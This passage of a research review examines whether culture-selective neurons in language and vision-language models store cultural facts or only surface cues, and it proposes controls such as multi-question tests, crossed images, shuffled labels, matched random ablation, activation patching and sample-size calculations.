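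However, the probe and the generation task test opposite directions. The probe predicts the culture from a name such as Ukko, the Finnish sky god, while the generation task requires the model to produce the name given Finland and the sky god. A person may know that Ukko sounds Finnish or belongs to Finnish myth, yet be unable to recall the name when asked for the sky god. The probe can succeed using only a signal of which culture the name belongs to, so its success doesn't show that the model stores the link from the role to the name, let alone that something suppresses that link.

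Spelling accounts for part of the probe's success. A baseline that used only short letter sequences in the names identified the culture 60% of the time, compared with 79% for the average probe. The 79% is slightly inflated because it uses the best layer from each model. The selection task has a similar weakness, because a model may pick the only name among the ten that looks Japanese without knowing anything about the figure it refers to.

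The probe is also a poor guide to how much knowledge a model contains. The four Gemma models had the lowest probe scores, between 61% and 69%, but two of them produced more correct names than any other model. In five of the 18 models, selection accuracy was higher than probe accuracy, so those models must have used information that the probe didn't detect.

The wrong answers fit a lack of knowledge at least as well as suppression. If a dominant tradition were overriding the correct name, a model should keep giving the same substitute, such as Zeus. But when a model failed on all five paraphrases of a question, its five wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. Many were refusals, hedges or other figures from the right tradition. The selection task provides clearer evidence of a dominant tradition, since 49% of the errors on Roman figures were the Greek counterpart.

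Chelombitko and colleagues also replaced a layer's activations for a question about one culture with those for a question about another. The preferred name switched most often when the layer was in the last quarter of the model, which they take as evidence that the problem arises late. But the activations in the last layers nearly determine the next word, so replacing them should switch the answer whether or not the model had been suppressing anything. The test also covered only five roles and four pairs of cultures.

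The study's most convincing evidence of unexpressed knowledge comes from changing the language. Accepting a correct name in either English or a language associated with the tradition recovered 8 percentage points more names than the better of the two languages alone. A comparison with twice as many English questions indicated that the extra attempts didn't explain the gain. If a model can name a figure in Finnish but not in English, it has stored the name but can't retrieve it when asked in English. The gain is much smaller than the 65% of cases that the probe labels as suppressed, although the model may have stored some names that it can't retrieve in either language.

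Other research places the problem inside the models' representations. In *Entangled in Representations*, Haeun Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how representations of less-documented cultures overlap with those of dominant ones. They found that low-resource cultures were less susceptible to this kind of bias, probably because the models contain little information about them. Chelombitko and colleagues accept that both mechanisms could exist in one model. If a name is missing from an answer about Finland, the model may never have learned it, may have mixed it up with one from a neighbouring country, or may have learned it but failed to retrieve it for that question.

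### Knowledge overridden by the prompt

*The Culture Within* offers stronger causal evidence because it compares the same model's answers before and after an intervention. Its test set contains 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model must advise the host. According to the test set, people there do not open gifts immediately. When the prompt gave only the country, 58.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's free-form answers and 63.2% of Gemma-3-12B's matched the documented custom. When the prompt also stated a false custom, these figures fell to 17.6% and 16.2%.

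The researchers then prevented later tokens from attending to the false statement in any layer. On a sample of 400 situations, the share of matching answers rose from 18.0% to 58.0% in Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% in Gemma. This recovery is unsurprising, because blocking the statement in every layer is almost the same as deleting it. The results from blocking only a few layers are more informative. Blocking layers 12 to 15 in Llama produced 73% of the effect, and blocking layers 18 to 23 in Gemma produced 86%. Later tokens could still attend to the false custom in all other layers, but the models mostly went back to the answers they would have given without it.

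Some restored answers don't require knowledge of the country. When the prompt included neither a country nor a stated custom, Llama's answers still matched the documented custom 43.7% of the time and Gemma's 40.4%, because many customs agree with the models' default advice. Naming the country added 14.5 points for Llama and 22.8 for Gemma, and this gain is a better estimate of how much knowledge of a particular place contributes.

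Failures of this kind can occur without a false statement. In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B recognised some cultural taboos but violated them when answering English questions that only implied them.

Ablation can miss knowledge that a model stores but doesn't express. If the intact model already fails to produce a fact, removing the neurons that store it can't lower the model's score, so those neurons will look irrelevant. Removing neurons that promote a competing answer could even raise the score by allowing the model to produce the stored fact. This might explain some of the accuracy gains that Zhao and colleagues observed after ablation, although the gains could equally come from reducing the influence of misleading surface cues.

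## Controls that would separate knowledge from shortcuts

Asking several questions about the same photographed item can distinguish most of the things an ablated model might have lost, which a single wrong answer can't do. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have combined such questions with the ablation of culture-selective neurons, so the combined test described here is a proposal. Researchers have already used most of its parts for other purposes.

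### Four questions about one item

For the photograph of tilgul, the four questions would be:

1. Original: on which occasion do people eat the food in the picture?
2. Counting, which needs no cultural knowledge: how many pieces are on the plate?
3. Recognition: what is this sweet?
4. Recall in text, without the picture: on which occasion do people eat tilgul?

The model would answer all four questions before and after the neurons selected for India are ablated. The table shows which answers should go wrong, assuming the options for the festival and the sweet are all Indian. "Fails" means that accuracy drops more than it does when comparable random neurons are ablated.

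| What the ablated neurons carry | Original | Counting | Recognition | Recall in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision in general | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Ability to choose between options | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Surface cue, such as the sweet's texture | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Link from the sweet's appearance to its name | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Culture-identity signal | Mostly holds | Holds | Mostly holds | Holds |
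| Link from tilgul to its festival | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The clearest sign of a stored fact would be if the model still recognises the sweet but can't recall its festival, even when given the sweet's name. The test is worse at separating a texture detector from a stored name, because losing either one produces the same four results. A fifth question about the suspected cue, such as whether the sweet's surface is rough or smooth, would help. A model that has lost the texture detector should get it wrong, while one that has lost only the name should get it right.

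Researchers could test for a culture-identity signal by repeating the original question with one Indian festival and three from other countries. If the neurons store the link from tilgul to Makar Sankrant, ablation should do less harm than it does with four Indian festivals, because the model can still pick the only Indian option. If the neurons carry the identity signal instead, ablation should do more harm, because the model can no longer use the culture to choose the answer.

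The test needs questions that ask for a fact about the object beyond its name. CVQA provides only some of these, because many of its questions ask only for a name.

Other researchers have separated recognition from recall in intact models. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, asked 14 VLMs to name the main object or person in an image and discarded the images that a model got wrong. They then asked for a fact about the object or person and, where they could, asked the VLM's underlying language model the same question with the name in text. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the image than with the name. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) reports a similar gap in models of various designs and sizes. The four question types will therefore differ in difficulty even in the intact model, so researchers should measure each type's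 drop in accuracy against its own accuracy in that model.

*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) examined VLMs that reason in writing before they answer. Most of their errors came from misidentifying the object, and the models answered most of these questions correctly once the researchers named it. If ablated models fail in the same way, they lose many of the answers in image tests because they don't recognize the object, and they should still recall the facts in text tests.

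### Mixed outcomes

Real results may not match any row of the table. For example, recognition and recall in text might both fail while counting still works. The ablated set may contain some neurons that detect tilgul and others that store facts about it, which is plausible when researchers remove about 5,300 neurons at once. Or the same neurons may represent tilgul whether it appears as a picture or as a word. Ablating neurons in the early and late layers separately could show which is true. Checking individual items would also help, since a five-point drop on both question types could come from different foods.

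Another possibility is that the model fails only the original question. It can then name the sweet in the picture and recall the festival from the name, but can't do one after the other. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) describes an intact model with this problem and concludes that recognition and recall are deeply entangled.

Venhoff and colleagues found a likely reason why vision-language models (VLMs) fail to recall facts about pictured objects that their language models can recall from text. Language models retrieve facts about a named object partly through early layers, at the position of the name. In three LLaVA models, the representation of a pictured object formed too late for those layers to use it. For questions that the language model answered correctly and the VLM did not, the researchers copied the language model's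 early MLP outputs into the VLM. This corrected an average of 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. Ablation that delays recognition by a few layers could therefore block access to a fact without erasing it.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a correct answer in text after ablation would be better evidence that the ablated neurons don't store the knowledge than it would be in a LLaVA model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B used similar layers for pictures and names, so losing a stored fact should harm both its answer to the original question and its recall in text. In the LLaVA models, ablation could damage recall from pictures without affecting recall from names.

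Even if no question type fails, the model may have stored the fact both in the ablated neurons and elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Other parts of a model can also compensate during ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites research in which this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

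### Crossed images

To tell whether a neuron responds to a dish or to its setting, researchers need pictures that pair each dish with each setting. The table gives made-up activation probabilities for one neuron.

| | Indian kitchen | Norwegian kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Indian dish | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Norwegian dish | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Ordinary photographs tend to show dishes in their home settings, so they would provide only the values 0.30 and 0.08. The difference of 0.22 would make the neuron look strongly selective for India, but the full table shows that changing the kitchen accounts for 0.18 of it and changing the dish for only 0.04. The same design works for photographic style. Researchers could photograph dishes from both countries with one phone, in the same light and at the same image size, and then photograph each dish again with other cameras.

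Kim and colleagues built 12,350 suitable images by combining each dish with each background, but nobody appears to have recorded or ablated culture-selective neurons on them. The set has only ten backgrounds per continent, so a study of individual countries would need more backgrounds.

The two explanations also predict different effects of ablation on crossed images. If the neurons selected for Japan detect Japanese streets, removing them should lower accuracy on a Japanese dish in a Japanese street but raise it on an Indian dish in the same street, because the background would mislead the model less. If the neurons store facts about Japanese food, removing them should lower accuracy on the Japanese dish in any setting and barely change accuracy on the Indian dish.

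### Shuffled labels

Any scoring method that selects the top 1% of neurons will always return some neurons, even if none of them has anything to do with culture. A null baseline shows what the method finds when the culture labels are meaningless.

Such controls are well established for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned a random label to each word and trained probes to predict it. One probe with a hidden layer identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, but it also learned the random labels with 92.8% accuracy. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. The first probe's high score on parts of speech was therefore weak evidence about the model's vectors, because the probe could memorise even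 random labels.

For culture neurons, researchers could shuffle the culture labels in both halves of CVQA and run the whole procedure, including the ablation, on the resulting fake cultures. Each shuffle would produce a self-cross gap due to chance. If the real gap were larger than the gaps from all of 19 shuffles, the result would be significant at the 5% level. This would take a lot of compute, since testing 25 sets of neurons on 5,196 questions requires about 130,000 answers per shuffle.

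Shuffling all the labels breaks their link to surface cues as well as to culture, so it can rule out only chance. A partial shuffle can test for a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among states at the same position in the model's reasoning, because a probe could score well just by detecting that position. The probes still did better on the real labels, so they were not relying on position alone.

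In CVQA, researchers could shuffle the photographs' culture labels within each question category. Each fake culture would then have the same category mix as a real one, but with photographs from all over the world. If the fake cultures produced a gap of −2 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, category mix alone could explain about 40% of the real gap of −4.88. All questions about one photograph should get the same shuffled label, much as *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels instead of single steps.

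Another version would test whether the method picks up differences between individual annotators. Each country–language pair in CVQA had about two annotators, so researchers who knew which annotator supplied each picture could treat the two sets of questions as if they came from separate cultures. If ablating the neurons selected for one annotator mainly harmed performance on that annotator's questions, the method would be detecting personal style or favourite topics.

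Random labels are not a perfectly neutral baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's random task doesn't resemble natural language and that pure memorisation is the best way to solve it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random task dropped substantially when the vectors came from an untrained model, so the score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. The difference in score between real and shuffled culture labels will probably vary between models too, so researchers would need to measure it for each one.

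### Untrained and weak models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing findings with those from a network with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In the paper's example, a version of BERT with random weights processed 300 film reviews, and a probe could still predict to some extent whether a review was positive.

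A similar test for culture would keep a VLM's trained vision encoder, randomise its decoder, and rank the decoder's neurons with ConAct on the same photographs. If the margins were as large as in the trained model, they would reflect differences between the images, not anything the decoder had learned. This baseline couldn't test the effects of ablation, because the randomised model couldn't answer questions.

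A trained model that does badly on the task is another useful comparison. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Disabling the neurons that mattered most for one task reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

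Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the same neurons might matter for all of them because of their topic. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an older model that represents word meanings but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its important neurons did not group by the three kinds of reasoning. For culture, researchers could look for Japan-selective neurons in a VLM that answers questions about Japan no better than chance. If it had as many as a VLM that answers them well, selectivity would not require the knowledge those questions test.

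### Matched random neurons

The existing studies compared culture-selective neurons with random ones but did not match the two sets for firing rate. For their main comparison, Zhao and colleagues drew one random set from all layers without fixing how many neurons came from each layer. Yamamoto and colleagues counted a drop as significant only if it reliably exceeded both the average drop over their ten random sets and the drop from a single set chosen at random.

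Disabling random neurons can lower accuracy a lot. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) disabled the 1% of units most associated with a grammatical rule by setting them to an average value. This lowered accuracy by an average of 7.88%, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%.

A better-matched control set would pair each selected neuron with another from the same layer that fires equally often on the target culture's inputs. Suppose a neuron selected for India fires on 30% of the tokens in Indian questions and 10% of those in other questions. A neuron that fires on 30% of the tokens in both would be a suitable match, because ablating either one removes its activity on 30% of the tokens in Indian questions. If ablating the selected neurons still hurt performance on those questions more than ablating their matches, firing rate could not be the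 reason. Ideally, paired neurons would also have similar typical activation sizes and similar row lengths in the output matrix O, which together determine how much a neuron adds when it fires.

### Alternatives to zero

Zero is an arbitrary activation value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, so errors after zeroing a neuron may come from disrupting the model rather than from removing information. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also considers replacing it with a constant chosen to harm the model's performance as little as possible.

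The choice of ablation method matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement* found that drops from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.99 or higher in most of the models tested, where average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.54. Han and colleagues obtained similar results with zero, mean and resample ablation. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for the neurons that Zhao and colleagues selected.

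Mean ablation could also help separate a culture-identity signal from facts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the reference inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on every Indian input and 0.1 on all others. Replacing its activation on an Indian input with the average over Indian inputs changes nothing. Replacing it with the average over 25 cultures, including India's, with the same number of inputs from each, lowers it to about 0.18, which removes most of the signal.

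If the selected neurons carry only a culture-identity signal, replacing their activations with their average over Indian questions should hurt performance on Indian questions only a little, while using their average over all cultures should hurt it much more. If the neurons respond to particular foods or festivals, their activations vary from one Indian question to the next, so either replacement should hurt performance. This comparison would not distinguish facts from surface cues, because a cue such as bright cloth also appears in only some Indian pictures.

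### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, which can show whether the activations affect the output and what information they carry. It detects only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model process the landmark, and copying them from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum shows which parts process the language.

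In a test for culture, researchers could ask the model in one run when people eat tilgul, and in the other when people eat kashiwa mochi, a Japanese rice cake associated with Children's Day. Both runs would use the same four options in the same order: Makar Sankrant, Rakshabandhan, Children's Day and Tanabata (a Japanese star festival). The researchers would copy the activations of the neurons selected for India and Japan from the kashiwa mochi run into the tilgul run, and repeat this with many pairs of foods.

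| Answer after patching | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Usually the festival of the other food | The activations identify the food or carry the fact about it |
| Either Japanese festival, about equally often | The activations carry only the label "Japan" |
| Usually the original festival | The activations are not enough to change the answer, or other parts compensate |
| Often the other Indian festival | The patch damaged the original information without replacing it |

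Even if the answer switched to Children's Day, that would not show that the copied neurons store the fact. They might only represent the food as kashiwa mochi, with later layers retrieving the festival. Copying the same activations into a run that asks for the main ingredient of tilgul could test this. If the answer changes from sesame to rice, the activations carry the identity of the food. If it remains sesame, they may carry something specific to the festival.

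Patching between two foods from the same culture would be an even cleaner test. Modak, a sweet dumpling, is associated with the Indian festival of Ganesh Chaturthi, and tilgul with Makar Sankrant. A signal that means only "India" would be the same for both foods, so copying it couldn't change the answer. If copying activations from modak to tilgul switched the model's answer from Makar Sankrant to Ganesh Chaturthi, those activations would have to carry something more specific than the culture.

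Chelombitko and colleagues swapped whole layers between questions about different mythologies, but nobody appears to have patched only the culture-selective neurons. Patching those neurons would be easier with text than with images, because an image has no single position that corresponds to the word "tilgul".

Patching can also mislead. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the results can depend on how researchers change the input and measure the effect. Backup components are a problem here too, because if either of two components is enough to produce an answer, replacing one may change nothing.

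Patching a direction across many neurons, such as an SAE feature, rather than individual neurons raises a different problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that this can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In one of its examples, cited by *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching a direction in an MLP block reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, while patching the entire block increased it by 8%. Comparing each direction patch with a patch of the whole block's output would help detect such cases.

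### An invented culture

With real cultures, nobody knows exactly which facts and cues a model learned in training. Researchers could avoid this problem by teaching a model about an invented culture. Nobody appears to have tried this with culture-selective neurons.

The researchers would invent a country, perhaps called Velmora, with its own dishes and festivals, and link each dish to a festival at random. They would then train three copies of one VLM:

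- The "facts" copy learns which festival goes with each dish. Every dish appears equally often in many settings and photographic styles, so style reveals nothing about the culture.
- The "label" copy sees the same varied pictures but learns only that the dishes are Velmoran.
- The "style" copy sees pictures of ordinary objects, all in one distinctive style, and learns that pictures in this style come from Velmora.

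All three copies could learn to identify whether a picture comes from Velmora, but only one would contain any facts about its festivals. If ConAct and ablation produced equally large self-cross gaps in all three copies on questions about origin, a large gap would not be evidence of stored facts. The researchers could also use the copies to check whether the four-question test correctly identifies each kind of information.

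If all the invented names had similar spellings, the model could recognise the culture from letter patterns. If each fact appeared in only one sentence, the model might memorise the wording. Training another copy with the festivals reassigned would show whether the answers came from the new facts or from associations the model already had.

Even a successful experiment would leave some doubt about real cultures. Models learn about India from many kinds of text during their original training, and brief extra training on Velmora might store facts in different layers or in fewer neurons. The experiment would show whether the method can distinguish knowledge from cues under known conditions, but not which of the two it found in CVQA.

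### The number of questions

Comparing two question types requires more data than measuring one drop. Suppose that ablation lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points more on the original questions than on the counting questions. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the approximate number of items needed for each type is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2f / d²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The difference d is 0.05, and f is the discordance rate, the share of items that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. With f = 0.126, the result is about 790 items per type.

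The 12.6% is the flip rate that Zhao and colleagues measured for ConAct in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It includes changes from one wrong answer to another, so the discordance rate is probably lower. The counting answers might also change less often. If only 4.7% of them changed, as with random ablation, about 540 items per type would be enough.

The formula assumes that items are independent, but CVQA has about two questions per photograph, and ablation may affect both in the same way. If changes to the two answers correlated at 0.3, the required number of items would rise by about 30%, to roughly 1,030. Asking both question types about the same photographs could offset part of this increase.

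The table shows the smallest difference between two drops that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting if the discordance rate is 12.6% and the items are independent.

| Items per question type | Detectable difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14.1 |
| 150 | 11.5 |
| 200 | 9.9 |
| 790 | 5.0 |
| 5,196 | 2.0 |

The test half of CVQA has between 100 and 206 questions for each country–language pair, so it could reveal only very large differences for a single culture. Of the 25 groups that Zhao and colleagues used, only the Spanish-speaking group, which combines seven countries, has more than 790 test questions. A test pooled over all cultures is feasible even if many of the 5,196 questions are unsuitable. It would show what the selected neurons do on average, though what they do could differ between, say, Japan and Romania.

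Testing 25 cultures separately also increases the risk of false positives. At the 5% level, about one culture would appear to show an effect even if none did. Dividing the threshold by 25 would correct for this, but each culture would then need about 1,560 items per question type instead of 790. Even without the correction, the 25 cultures would need 19,750 items per question type, almost twice as many questions as CVQA contains in total.
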